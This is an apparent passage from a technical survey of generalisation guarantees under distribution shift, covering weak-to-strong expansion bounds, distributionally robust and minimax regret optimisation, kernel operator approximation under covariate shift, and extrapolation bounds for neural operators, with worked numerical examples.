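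The limits of 5% and 37% follow from these figures only if no paraphrase ever changes the student's label. That assumption is optimistic, but the theory does not require it. Lang and colleagues call a student robust at an input if its label changes on at most a share η of the neighbours. If labels change on 1% of neighbours on average, then at most 10% of inputs can have labels that change on more than 10% of their neighbours. Allowing these changes requires a stronger expansion condition, which must hold even when the definition ignores the rarest links between neighbours.

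*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) builds on these bounds and points out that filtering the teacher's labels more strictly by confidence removes errors but also makes the labelled inputs less like the unlabelled ones. This weakens the case for generalising from one to the other.

Other theories explain the student's gain without neighbourhoods. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) explains it by how much the student and teacher disagree. For squared error, this is a form of Pythagoras' theorem. If the student is the closest model to the teacher in a convex class that contains the truth, its error is lower than the teacher's by at least the mean squared difference between their predictions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removes the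 requirement that the class be convex.

### Can anyone check the assumption?

Expansion is hard to verify because it describes the whole distribution, and a sample may contain no neighbours. In the normal-distribution example with d = 100, neighbours are at most 0.1 apart, but two random inputs from a class are usually about 1.4 apart. Wei and colleagues therefore used images from BigGAN, a generative model, which let them search everything it could produce. They found correctly classified neighbours close to typical misclassified images, whereas the nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away. This supports the expansion assumption for BigGAN's images, but not necessarily for real photographs.

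Lang and colleagues made the problem easier by requiring expansion only for sets that some student could produce through its correct or incorrect predictions. They proved that a finite sample can reveal whether those sets expand, given a way to generate neighbours. For film reviews, they generated neighbours with a paraphrasing model and GPT-4. Finding the set that expands least is still intractable, so they trained several students and took the smallest expansion they found, though the true minimum could be lower. The check also requires true labels to separate the teacher's mistakes from its correct labels, so a learner without target labels cannot use it to decide whether to trust the bound.

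### Labels spread over finitely many steps

Cai and colleagues assume that their minimisation problem has been solved and do not analyse how training reaches the solution. Garg and colleagues object that such analyses ignore how labels spread when training has finitely many steps and examples. They worry that useful transformations may be rare. Suppose only one random distortion in 10,000 connects a target image to a correctly labelled neighbour. If training draws one distortion of each image per pass, there is a 99% chance that it has never drawn the useful one after 100 passes, yet R_B(g) counts every possible change in full.

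Garg and colleagues instead follow self-training step by step in a simplified model. One feature predicts the label in both distributions, while several others predict it perfectly in the source but are pure noise in the target. The classifier repeatedly labels the target inputs and takes a gradient step towards its own labels. If the reliable feature is strong enough relative to the noise, accuracy on the target approaches 100%. If it is too weak, the first pseudolabels mostly follow the noise, training reinforces the mistake, and accuracy ends up near 50%. The analysis assumes unlimited unlabelled data, so it addresses the objection about steps but not the one about examples.

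The objection does not invalidate the bound, because the proof by Cai and colleagues also works for a classifier that falls short of the optimum. The classifier's actual inconsistency replaces μ, and if the classifier disagrees with the teacher on 2Δ more of the source than the true labelling does, the bound grows by 8rΔ/γ. The theory cannot predict whether training will make these quantities small.

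More training may not help either. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, study gradient descent on a small nonlinear network that learns from a linear teacher. With plenty of data, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training, but they observe that overtraining can then make the student worse. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly notes that too much training on the teacher's labels can make a student forget something useful it had already learned.

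### Where a stability bound could enter

With a finite sample, Cai and colleagues need to bound the student's inconsistency on new inputs and its disagreement with the teacher. They do so by uniform convergence, with bounds from Wei and colleagues that hold for all networks of a given architecture at once. The main term is of order

√(width)·(sum of the norms of the weight matrices)/(t√n),

where t is a margin that measures how much disturbance the network's layers can withstand before its prediction changes. Wei and colleagues remark that any other generalisation bound would work too.

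Uniform stability could therefore replace this step, although neither paper works this out. Suppose the teacher is fixed and the student trains on n source and n target inputs. The stability argument can still swap a training input for a fresh draw from the same distribution, and inconsistency is an average over the same two distributions. The stability bound needs no shift term because expansion already deals with the shift.

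Two changes are necessary. First, the loss should rise gradually as the margin between the class scores falls below t, because a loss that only records whether a label changes can jump from 0 to 1 when one training example changes, so β could be 1. If replacing an example moves every score by at most s, the gradual loss moves by at most 2s/t. Second, the hard limit on inconsistency should become a penalty, since a small change in the data could otherwise move the solution a long way. Kernel methods with a squared penalty on differences between neighbours' scores would then have β of order 1/(λnt). For deep networks, β would usually still be too large.

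The bound multiplies β by a large factor, so even a small β can weaken it considerably. With c = 1.5, r = 2 and γ = 0.5, β contributes through both the inconsistency and the disagreement with the teacher, adding a total of 176β to the bound on the expected target error. For n = 10,000, this is about 0.018 if β = 1/n, but 1.76 if β = 1/√n.

Using held-out inputs is simpler, since neither quantity depends on target labels. If a search finds no inconsistency on any of 10,000 held-out inputs from the mixture, the true rate of inconsistency is below 0.0003 with 95% confidence. A rate this low adds at most 0.048 to the bound, with no assumption about stability or network size. But unlabelled inputs are not enough to determine whether c is 1.5 or 1.05.

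## Uniform convergence over a family of test distributions

A learner with no data from the target distribution may still be able to list the distributions the target could be. For example, the makers of a speech recogniser may not know what share of its users will be children, but they can ask for a guarantee that holds for any share.

Suppose there are K possible targets Q_1, …, Q_K, each a reweighting of P with a known density ratio w_j that never exceeds B. Write R_j(f) for the risk of f on Q_j, and R̂_j(f) for its weighted empirical risk, which estimates R_j(f) from source examples. Uniform convergence now has to hold for all models in the class F and all weightings at once. If F is finite, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the K·|F| pairs show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

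|R̂_j(f) − R_j(f)| ≤ BM·√(ln(2K|F|/δ)/(2n)) for every f and j.

With 1,000 models, ten weightings, B = 4, M = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the error is at most 0.10. Increasing the number of weightings to 1,000 raises this bound only to 0.12.

A bound that holds for every target distribution also holds for their mixtures, because the risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the risks on its parts. Two weightings are therefore enough for the speech recogniser, one for an audience of children and one for adults. If children supply a tenth of the training recordings, B is 10.

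### Worst risk and worst regret

*Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) chooses the model whose largest risk over the family is lowest. Its weakness is that a noisy target distribution can determine which model is chosen, because risk includes noise that no model can predict.

Suppose the model predicts a single constant and is scored by squared error. Labels on target a have mean 0 and variance 1, while labels on target b always equal 1. The lowest risk any constant attains is 1 on a and 0 on b, and a prediction's regret on a target is its risk minus this minimum.

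| Prediction | Risk on a | Risk on b | Regret on a | Regret on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Minimising the worst risk, as DRO does, gives a prediction of 0, which has the same regret on b as predicting 1 would have on a. Minimising the worst regret gives 1/2. If the noise variance on a is v < 1, DRO predicts (1 − v)/2. More noise on a therefore moves the DRO prediction further from the best prediction for b, even though the best prediction for each target stays the same.

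*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes minimising the worst regret instead. In its example, one target always produces 0.1, the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the learner must predict either 0.3 or 0.6. DRO picks 0.6, because its worst risk is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for predicting 0.3. But predicting 0.6 has a worst regret of 0.21, while predicting 0.3 has a worst regret of only 0.03.

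Minimising worst-case regret can also lead to a poor choice. Suppose three models have risks (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.51, 0.4) on two targets. The second model has the lowest worst-case regret, 0.5, but its risk is only 0.01 lower than the third's on the first target and 0.5 higher on the second. Agarwal and Zhang accept that DRO arguably does better in such cases. Low regret doesn't imply accuracy either. If the labels on some target are fair coin flips, every classifier has an error of 1/2 and a regret of 0 there.

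### The finite-sample theorem

Minimax regret optimisation returns the model f̂ that minimises the largest empirical regret,

max over j of [R̂_j(f) − min over f′ in F of R̂_j(f′)].

Agarwal and Zhang prove a bound for it under these conditions:

- The n training examples are independent draws from P, and the learner knows all K density ratios exactly.
- The loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most L times the change in the prediction.
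- The weight w_j never exceeds B_j, which is at most B, and its mean square under P is at most σ_j².

The complexity of F enters through its covering number N. This is the smallest number of models such that every model in F is within 1/(nLB) of one of them at every input. Let d = 1 + ln(N/δ) + ln(K/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of f̂ on every target is at most

(lowest worst regret of any model in F) + O(max over j of [σ_j·√(d/n) + B_j·d/n]).

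More data cannot reduce the lowest achievable worst-case regret, which is 1/4 in the example with targets a and b. This regret is small only if a single model is nearly optimal on every target. The joint error in the discrepancy bound expresses a similar requirement.

The rest of the bound comes from uniform convergence:

1. For a fixed model and weighting, Bernstein's inequality limits the error of R̂_j(f) in terms of σ_j and B_j.
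2. A union bound extends this to all N models in the cover and all K weightings. Every other model is so close to one in the cover that its weighted loss differs by at most 1/n.
3. If all errors are at most ε, every empirical regret is within 2ε of the true one. The worst regret of f̂ is therefore at most 4ε above the lowest possible.

For 1,000 models and ten weightings that each have the mean square (3.25) and maximum (4) of the two-input example, ε is about 0.093 at n = 10,000 and 95% confidence. The bound then adds 0.37 to the lowest worst regret, or 0.037 with a million examples.

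DRO has a similar bound on its worst risk, but this bound is less informative about the easier targets. If one model f\* is best on every target, minimax regret achieves a risk close to R_j(f\*) on each target j, whereas DRO is only guaranteed a worst risk close to the largest R_j(f\*). Suppose two targets have the same mean, noise variances of 0.25 and 0.01, and equally many training examples. Near the mean, the noisier target always has the larger risk, so DRO estimates the mean from that target's examples alone. Minimax regret uses the midpoint of the two sample means, which has about a quarter of the variance.

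For squared error, a convex class, and predictions and labels between −1 and 1, Agarwal and Zhang reduce the added term to order √(r·Bd/n) + Bd/n, where r is the lowest achievable worst-case regret. If one model is best on every distribution, r is zero and the term shrinks as 1/n. They contrast this with an example in which DRO's worst-case risk approaches its optimum only at rate 1/√n. However, the two target distributions in that example have equal noise and means 1 apart, so r is 1/4 and the midpoint is optimal for both methods. An error of ξ from the midpoint raises the worst-case regret by |ξ| + ξ², and ξ is of order 1/√n for both methods, so the example shows no advantage for minimax regret.

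One extreme target can loosen the bound for all the others, because the error term takes a maximum over the family. A scaled version of the method divides each regret by σ̂_j + B_j/√n, where σ̂_j² is the mean squared weight in the sample. If one model is best on every target, each target's error then depends only on its own weights. For a family that contains both P and the target with ten two-valued inputs, this reduces a factor in the bound for P from about 360 to 1. But the error grows with d instead of √d.

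### Computing the solution

Agarwal and Zhang compute the solution as a game between a model and a set of probabilities on the weightings:

1. For each weighting, train a model on the weighted sample to find the lowest R̂_j.
2. Give every weighting probability 1/K.
3. Train a model to minimise the average of the R̂_j under the current probabilities.
4. Multiply each probability by exp(η times the new model's empirical regret on that target), rescale, and return to the third step.

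With a suitable η, a model drawn at random from those trained over T rounds has expected empirical regret on each target at most 2B√(ln K/T) above the lowest possible worst-case regret. For targets a and b, the first round gives the prediction 1/2, which has equal regret on both, so the probabilities never change. Replacing the regrets with risks gives an algorithm for DRO. The risk on a is then larger than the risk on b at every positive prediction, so the probability moves to a and the prediction falls to 0.

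Agarwal and Zhang suggest n² rounds, which for 10,000 examples means training 100 million models, but about n rounds are enough to match the 1/√n rate. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) addresses how to compute the same objective, since excess risk is another name for regret.

### Families defined by a distance

Another common family contains every distribution within some distance r of the training sample. If that distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, the family can include distributions that give weight to examples P never produces.

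*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, August 2026) bounds the regret on the target for three training methods. Ordinary training minimises the empirical risk, and DRO minimises the worst risk within distance r of the sample. *Robust satisficing* accepts an empirical risk up to ε above the minimum and, within that limit, makes the risk grow as slowly as possible with distance from the sample. Let W be the Wasserstein distance between P and Q, and let G be the most that any model's loss changes per unit of distance.

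| Method | Terms for the shift and for robustness |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | G·W |
| DRO with radius r | G·max(W − r, 0) + penalty |
| Robust satisficing with tolerance ε | k·W + ε, where k ≤ G |

Each bound also contains the lowest risk on P minus the lowest risk on Q, and a sampling term of order 1/√n that comes from uniform convergence over the models. The theorems require a bounded set of possible examples and a bounded loss, but allow a shift of any size. If Q lies outside DRO's radius, the bound increases by G for each unit of distance beyond it.

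DRO's penalty is the largest possible rise in the best source model's risk within radius r. If that risk can rise by the full G·r, the total is never below G·W, so the DRO bound improves on ordinary training only when the best source model is less sensitive than G allows. Li and colleagues give an example with loss |1 − xz|, where the learner chooses x between 0 and 1 and z is always 1 in the source. Ordinary training gives x = 1, as does DRO for any r below 1. Robust satisficing with ε = 0.6 gives x = 0.4, which reduces the loss from 2 to 0.2 if z becomes 3 but raises it from 0 to 0.6 if z stays at 1.

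The right r or ε therefore depends on the shift. Li and colleagues find that their bounds favour DRO when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, and can favour robust satisficing when the direction is known but the size is badly underestimated.

A different proof avoids uniform convergence over the models altogether. Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write V(f) for the largest risk of f in the family. With f̂ the DRO solution and f\* the best model on Q,

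R_Q(f̂) − R_Q(f\*) = [R_Q(f̂) − V(f̂)] + [V(f̂) − V(f\*)] + [V(f\*) − R_Q(f\*)].

If Q belongs to the family, R_Q(f̂) is at most V(f̂), which is at most V(f\*) because f̂ minimises V. The difference R_Q(f̂) − R_Q(f\*) is therefore at most V(f\*) − R_Q(f\*), which involves no model except f\*.

Zeng and Lam apply this to the *maximum mean discrepancy*, the distance between the average kernel feature vectors of two distributions. Let D be this distance between P and Q, κ² the largest value of k(z, z), and H the RKHS norm of the loss of f\* as a function of the example. If the radius is D + (κ/√n)(1 + √(2 ln(1/δ))), the regret on Q is at most 2H times the radius. With κ = H = 1, D = 0.1, n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the bound is 0.27, and more source data cannot reduce it below 0.2. The corresponding bound for ordinary training multiplies D by the largest RKHS norm of the loss of any model in the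 class, which can be far greater than 2H.

This theorem assumes more about the shift than the one by Li and colleagues, because the learner must know D, or an upper limit on it, to set the radius. The proof still contains a uniform argument, because the distance is itself a maximum over all functions of norm 1 in the RKHS. If the losses in F are a small part of the corresponding ball of radius H, ordinary uniform convergence gives a better bound. With the Wasserstein distance, the maximum is over all functions of slope at most 1, and in d > 2 dimensions the sampling term shrinks only as n^(−1/d). The loss of f\* must also belong to the RKHS. For a Gaussian kernel no nonzero polynomial does, which excludes the squared error of a linear model. Zeng and Lam extend the theorem for P itself to smooth losses outside the RKHS, but at a rate that depends on log n instead of n.

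### Too small a family, too large a family, too large a model

A guarantee for a family of test distributions is weak for a target Q far outside the family. If the total variation distance from Q to the nearest member is t, the regret on Q can be up to 2Mt greater than on that member. If the family consists of reweightings of P, t is at least the probability under Q of inputs that P never produces.

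Making the family large enough to be safe weakens the bound. If it contains all reweightings with weights of at most B, one of them concentrates on the examples that a given classifier gets wrong, so a classifier with a source error of 5% has a worst risk of 20% for B = 4 and 100% for B = 20. If a random quarter of the labels are flipped, every classifier has an error of at least 25%. For B = 4 all their worst risks are then 100%, and DRO gives no basis for choosing between them. The worst regrets are also 100% if F contains the opposite of every classifier. Allowing only weights that depend on the input avoids this, because the worst risk of the true rule then stays at 25%. But Agarwal and Zhang note that the simple formulas for the worst weighting no longer apply under this restriction.

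For large neural networks, the theorem on minimax regret gives no useful bound. Suppose a network can fit every labelling of some n inputs with zeros and ones. Two models that fit different labellings differ by 1 at some input, so the cover must contain at least 2ⁿ models. Then d is at least 0.69n, and the error term is at least 0.83σ_j + 0.69B_j before constants, which exceeds 1, the largest possible loss. As with importance weighting, the training objective also has the same value for all networks that fit the training data perfectly.

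### Replacing uniform convergence with stability

For K known weightings, the weighted stability bound can replace uniform convergence over models. The argument below is a derivation, not a published theorem. Apply that bound to each weighting with failure probability δ/K. With probability at least 1 − δ, every target satisfies

R_j(A_S) − R̂_j(A_S) ≤ β + ((1 + B)β + BM/n)·√(n ln(K/δ)/2).

This bound does not depend on the size of F. For n = 10,000, M = 1, B = 4, β = 1/n and δ = 1%, the right-hand side is 0.14 for one weighting, 0.17 for ten and 0.22 for a thousand. The bound also covers all mixtures of the targets.

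A bound on regret also requires a bound on R̂_j(f_j), the weighted empirical risk of the best model f_j on Q_j. Since f_j does not depend on the sample, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, R̂_j(f_j) exceeds R_j(f_j) by at most h = BM√(ln(K/δ)/(2n)) for all j at once. The lowest weighted empirical risk in F is at most R̂_j(f_j), so with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the regret of A_S on every target is at most its empirical regret plus the stability bound plus h. For ten weightings, the last two terms add up to 0.24.

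This certifies any stable algorithm, but minimax training may not be stable enough. Add a penalty λ‖f‖² to the largest empirical regret, for a kernel method with a convex loss. Replacing one example changes each empirical regret by at most 2BM/n, and the curvature of the penalty then gives

β ≤ Lκ·√(2BM/(λn)).

Here β is of order 1/√n, whereas training with one fixed weighting gives 1/n. The slower rate comes at least partly from the problem itself, because the solution often lies where the regrets on two targets are equal. If the two regret curves are nearly parallel there, a tiny vertical shift in one of them moves the crossing point a long way. At this rate, the bound above does not shrink as n grows. The newer proofs that remove the factor of √n also work with bounded weights, but their constants are large.

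Fixing a grid of mixtures of the weightings in advance avoids this instability. The learner trains one penalised model for each mixture, applies the union bound to all pairs of models and targets, and keeps the model with the lowest certified bound on its worst-case regret. Each model has β at most BL²κ²/(λn). In convex problems, training on some mixture gives the minimax solution, so a fine grid comes close to it. Ten weightings mixed in steps of 0.1 give 92,378 models. With β = 4/n and the other values as before, certifying all of them instead of one raises the bound on the difference between R_j and R̂_j from 0.45 to 0.73. The computation needed to train them all is a more serious obstacle.

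Stability bounds are usually too loose to give a useful guarantee for large networks, because β is too large. If the weights are known, held-out source data can provide one instead. With 10,000 held-out examples and B = 4, Hoeffding's inequality gives 99% confidence that none of the ten target risks exceeds its weighted estimate by more than about 0.07, whatever the network's size or stability.

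## Operator approximation under covariate shift

In kernel least squares, the model with the lowest target risk solves a linear equation whose two sides are averages over Q. Operator approximation estimates these averages from source data and bounds how far the resulting solution is from the true one. Chen and colleagues list it among the ways to get guarantees under shift without using stability. The method's bounds have no shift term, so the target risk approaches its minimum as n grows, but they hold only under covariate shift and when the solution is smooth.

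### The equation for the best target model

Kernel least squares looks for the function f in an RKHS that minimises E_Q[(f(x) − y)²]. At the minimum, a small change to f in any direction leaves the risk unchanged to first order, which gives

E_Q[k(x,·)f(x)] = E_Q[k(x,·)y].

The left-hand side is a linear operator applied to f. This is the *covariance operator* C_Q, which multiplies each kernel function k(x,·) by f(x) and averages the results over target inputs. The learner has labels only for source inputs, but under covariate shift it can estimate both sides with density-weighted source averages:

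(1/n)·Σ w(x_i)·k(x_i,·)·f(x_i) = (1/n)·Σ w(x_i)·k(x_i,·)·y_i.

With the linear kernel k(x, x′) = xx′, every function in the RKHS has the form f(x) = ax, and the operator multiplies a by the mean squared input. In the earlier example with inputs 1 and 2, this mean is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 under P and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.4 under Q. With the weights 0.25 and 4, the source average becomes 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 × 4 = 3.4, which equals the mean under Q.

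Using the wrong operator can still give the right model. If the average label is 1.5 at input 1 and 3 at input 2, the right-hand side is 2.4 under P and 5.1 under Q, so the slope is 1.5 under both. But if the average labels are 1 and 3, no line through the origin fits both, and the best slope is 2/1.6 = 1.25 under P and 5/3.4 ≈ 1.47 under Q. An unweighted learner converges to 1.25, so its target risk stays 0.17 above that of the best line under Q.

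### Regularisation schemes

With a richer kernel, the operator has infinitely many eigenvalues μ_1 ≥ μ_2 ≥ …, which shrink towards zero. Solving the equation means dividing by these eigenvalues, which magnifies any noise when they are close to zero. A regularisation scheme therefore replaces 1/μ with a function g_λ(μ) that never exceeds a constant times 1/λ. The table shows how much of the true solution three schemes recover from noiseless data when λ = 0.1.

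| Scheme | g_λ(μ) | Recovered at μ = 1 | Recovered at μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tikhonov (kernel ridge regression) | 1/(μ + λ) | 91% | 9% |
| Tikhonov, iterated twice | (1 − (λ/(μ + λ))²)/μ | 99% | 17% |
| Spectral cut-off | 1/μ if μ ≥ λ, otherwise 0 | 100% | 0% |

Tikhonov regularisation removes a fraction λ/(μ + λ) of the solution's component with eigenvalue μ, even where the data determine that component well. This error is of order λ however smooth the solution is, a limitation called *saturation*. Iterating m times reduces the error to order λ^m, and spectral cut-off has no such limit. The exponent of λ is the scheme's *qualification*, which is 1 for Tikhonov, m for m iterations and infinite for cut-off.

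Gizewski, Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *On a Regularization of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in RKHS*, analysed this general class of schemes under covariate shift. Weighted ridge regression is a special case. They also linked the problem to estimating the density ratio, which solves an equation of the same kind,

E_P[k(x,·)w(x)] = E_Q[k(x,·)].

The reweighted equation uses w only at the training inputs, so the learner needs the values of w only there, as Pereverzyev explains in *Regularized Radon-Nikodym differentiation and some of its applications*.

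The accuracy of the weighted operator depends on the kernel used to estimate w. Suppose the data are unlimited and the kernel is 1 for equal inputs and 0 for different ones. Tikhonov regularisation with parameter α then estimates w(x) as Q(x)/(P(x) + α). For α = 0.01, the estimates are 0.247 and 3.81, and the weighted operator is 3.25 instead of 3.4. A linear kernel can only represent ratios proportional to x. It gives 1.125 and 2.25, which makes the operator 2.7, and more data will not correct this. Saturation also affects density-ratio estimates, and *Overcoming Saturation in Density Ratio Estimation by Iterated Regularization* (2024) again uses iteration to overcome it.

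### Smoothness and convergence rates

How fast the target risk converges depends on how much of the best predictor f\* lies along eigenvectors of C_Q with small eigenvalues μ_i. A *source condition* limits this amount. In its simplest form, it assumes that f\* = C_Q^r g for some function g in the RKHS and some r > 0, so the coefficient of f\* along the i-th eigenvector is μ_i^r times that of g. A larger r means a smoother f\*. The general form replaces C_Q^r with φ(C_Q), where φ is an increasing function with φ(0) = 0.

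Gizewski and colleagues proved rates for functions φ that split into simpler factors. In January 2026, Holzleitner, Pereverzyev and colleagues (2026), in *Towards regularized learning from functional data with covariate shift*, extended the analysis to outputs that are themselves functions, such as images. Their theorem assumes that w is known exactly and never exceeds B, that the outputs are bounded, and that the scheme's qualification is high enough for φ. Once n is large enough for the chosen λ, the root-mean-square distance between the trained model and f\* under Q is, up to constants and a factor of log(1/δ), at most

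B/(n√λ) + √(B·D(λ)/n) + √λ·φ(λ).

Here D(λ) = Σ μ_i/(μ_i + λ) is the *effective dimension*, roughly the number of eigenvalues above λ. The proof has three steps:

1. The weighted operator is an average of n independent random operators with mean C_Q. A concentration inequality limits its distance from C_Q, given that no weight exceeds B.
2. If the labels had no noise, the scheme would miss only the part of f\* that regularisation removes. The source condition limits this part to √λ·φ(λ), apart from sampling error.
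3. Label noise adds an error that g_λ can magnify only to a limited extent.

A smaller λ reduces the error from regularisation but increases the sampling error. If μ_i shrinks like i^(−a), with a > 1, and φ(t) = t^r, the best choice is λ = n^(−a/(2ar + a + 1)). The target risk then exceeds its minimum by an amount of order

n^(−(2ar + a)/(2ar + a + 1)).

For a = 2, this is n^(−4/5) at r = 1/2 and n^(−10/11) at r = 2. Tikhonov's guaranteed rate stops improving at r = 1/2, so reaching n^(−10/11) requires iterated Tikhonov with at least three iterations, or spectral cut-off. Holzleitner and colleagues point out that these exponents match the best possible ones without shift. The shift affects only the constants, since the main sampling term depends on n/B instead of n.

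The theorem does not account for errors in estimated weights. It relies on squared loss, because other losses generally do not lead to a linear equation. It also requires a fixed kernel, so it does not cover neural networks that learn their features, because feature learning changes the operator during training.

### When weighting is unnecessary

If w never exceeds B, then for any function f,

E_Q[(f − f\*)²] = E_P[w·(f − f\*)²] ≤ B·E_P[(f − f\*)²].

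Unweighted ridge regression therefore converges to f\* under Q whenever it does so under P. In *Optimally Tackling Covariate Shift in RKHS-Based Nonparametric Regression*, Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2023) show that unweighted kernel ridge regression, with a λ suited to B, attains the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor. This holds for a large family of kernels if f\* lies in the RKHS, and the learner needs to know only an upper bound on w. In contrast, minimising the empirical risk over functions of bounded norm can be strictly worse under shift. When w is unbounded but has a finite mean square, they use truncated weights.

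In the two-input example, weighting can increase the expected target risk. If the average labels are 1.5 and 3, a line fits them, and with label noise of variance 1 the expected excess target risk is about 2.1/n without weights and 3.8/n with them. If the average labels are 1 and 3, weighting removes an excess of 0.17 that would otherwise remain however large n is. Weighting is therefore most useful when the RKHS does not contain the best predictor. But the theorem of Holzleitner and colleagues assumes that the RKHS contains it, so their rates do not demonstrate this benefit.

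### Combining models and reconstructing faces

The best λ depends on a and r, which the learner does not know. Holzleitner and colleagues therefore train models with several values of λ and form the linear combination of them with the lowest weighted squared error on the source sample. They claim that, for l models, this combination is farther from f\* than the best combination by at most order l^(3/2)/√n.

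The proof treats the models as fixed, although they are trained on the same sample. If λ is so small that one model fits every training label, that model alone has zero weighted error, however badly it predicts on new data. Computing the combination on held-out source data would avoid the problem.

They tested the method on photographs of faces. The input was a sinogram, a set of projections like those from a CT scanner, and the output was the face. Each predicted face is a weighted sum of training faces, with coefficients that depend only on the inputs. The training data were 3,000 sharp faces with their sinograms, and the test inputs came from other faces and were blurred. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000. The first two columns of results are for a Gaussian kernel, and the last is for a combination of four kernels.

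| Blur | Best single λ | Six values of λ combined | Four kernels combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, on the sinogram | 6.96 | 8.10 | 7.37 |
| Motion, on the face | 4.21 | 4.90 | 3.95 |
| Gaussian, on the sinogram | 3.75 | 5.24 | 5.16 |
| Gaussian, on the face | 4.74 | 5.50 | 4.23 |

Combining the six values of λ gave errors 16% to 40% higher than those of the best single value. In all four cases, the errors were also higher than with the smallest λ alone. Combining the kernels as well gave a lower error each time than combining the λ values for any single kernel.

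The experiment does not show whether reweighting helped, because Holzleitner and colleagues report no unweighted baseline. It also violates the covariate shift assumption, because a sinogram that occurred in both the training and test data would need two different outputs. The correct output is the face with exactly those projections in the training data, but a sharper face in the test data.

### Learning an operator across domains

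A related method allows the best predictor to change from one domain to another, as long as the inputs reveal how it changes. Holzleitner, Pereverzyev and Zellinger (2023), in *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression*, assume that a linear operator maps each domain's average kernel feature vector to its best predictor, apart from random noise. They learn it in two steps:

1. Fit a kernel ridge regression in each of N training domains. Each domain may have its own kernel.
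2. Fit a penalised regression across the domains, with the average feature vectors as inputs and the fitted predictors as outputs.

For a new domain, the learner computes the average feature vector from unlabelled inputs and applies the operator to it. With the linear kernel, this reduces to predicting a slope from a mean input. If the best slope is 2.4 in a domain with mean input 1.2 and 3 in a domain with mean input 1.5, the fitted operator predicts a slope of 3.6 for Q, whose mean input is 1.8. The method cannot distinguish two domains that have the same inputs but different predictors.

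In this method, each domain counts as one example, so the PACS experiments, which use three domains, have a sample size of three. The error bound shrinks with the number of domains, N, at a rate between N^(−1/2) and N^(−1), but does not tend to zero if only the number of examples per domain grows. The bound also contains a factor of log(4/δ)/δ², which is about 1,750 at 95% confidence. As stated, the bound tends to zero as N grows even if each domain has only a few examples. Ridge regression on so few examples is generally biased, so this result relies on further assumptions linking the regressions within domains to the one across them.

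Blanchard and colleagues had earlier used the same kernel for every predictor and proved convergence, but not its rate. The 2023 paper claims to be the first to give finite-sample bounds for this setting. A stability bound should also be possible. Training and test domains are drawn independently from one distribution of domains, so the swap argument applies to whole domains, and the penalty limits how much any one domain can affect the operator.

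### Physical solution operators on shifted inputs

In scientific computing, the model has to learn the operator itself. For example, a *neural operator* might take the permeability of rock at every point and return the pressure of a fluid flowing through it. Each training example is a pair of functions. The input functions might be rougher at test time than in training, but the physical law stays the same, so this is a form of covariate shift.

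In *Out-of-distributional risk bounds for neural operators with applications to the Helmholtz equation*, Lara Benitez, Furuya and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict waves from the wave speed in a material. Their modified network gave reasonable predictions for several kinds of shifted input on which earlier networks failed. They bounded the error on shifted inputs using the Wasserstein distance and the network's Lipschitz constant, but acknowledged that their estimates of this constant are not tight.

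In September 2026, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, proved that the error can tend to zero even when this distance is large. Instead of adding a distance, they multiply the source error by the largest factor Δ by which the difference between two models can grow from the training region to the test region. For any model g in the class, the triangle inequality gives

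test error of f̂ ≤ test error of g + Δ·(source error of g + source error of f̂),

where the test error is the largest error on the test region and the source error is a root mean square.

For polynomials of degree q trained on [−1, 1] and tested on [−ω, ω], Δ is at most about qζ^q, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1). For the bound to shrink as q grows, the approximation error must shrink faster than Δ grows. This happens if f is holomorphic (extends smoothly to complex inputs) in a large enough region. For f(x) = 1/(x + 3) and ω = 1.5, the approximation error shrinks by a factor of about 5.8 per degree, while ζ is 2.6. At degree 10, the bound is about 0.003 before constants, but Δ can reach 150,000, so even tiny errors in the labels could make the prediction very inaccurate.

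With many input variables, Adcock and colleagues keep Δ at √k or less by choosing a suitable set of k polynomial terms. They describe f by a number b_i for each variable, which is smaller if f is smoother in that variable, and by an overall budget ε. Suppose variable i ranges over [−1, 1] in training and [−ω_i, ω_i] in testing, and let r_i = (ω_i + √(ω_i² − 1))^(2/p − 1) for some p between 0 and 1. The theorem requires

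Σ b_i·(r_i − 1) < ε,

and the products b_i·r_i must also decrease fast enough. With noiseless labels, the largest error anywhere in the test region then shrinks as (n/log⁴ n)^(1 − 1/p). A smaller p gives a faster rate but allows less extrapolation.

The bound depends only on the test region, so Q may put all its probability outside the training region, where the density ratio is infinite. This does not contradict the earlier argument with two labellings that agree on the source and differ on the target, because the class cannot contain both. The values of a holomorphic function on an interval determine it everywhere else.

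The condition is strict. For a test function of 32 variables whose nearest singularity is at −3, the predicted error falls roughly as n^(−0.41) when every ω_i is 1.1, and as n^(−0.15) when it is 1.2. Above about 1.34, the theorem no longer predicts convergence. In experiments, the error still fell at 1.6 and 1.8, which suggests the condition could be weaker. Those experiments used a different method, because the estimator in the theorem generally takes too long to compute.

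Noise also limits the accuracy. If every label may be off by up to 0.001, the best guarantee for p = 1/2 is of order 0.01, even with unlimited data.

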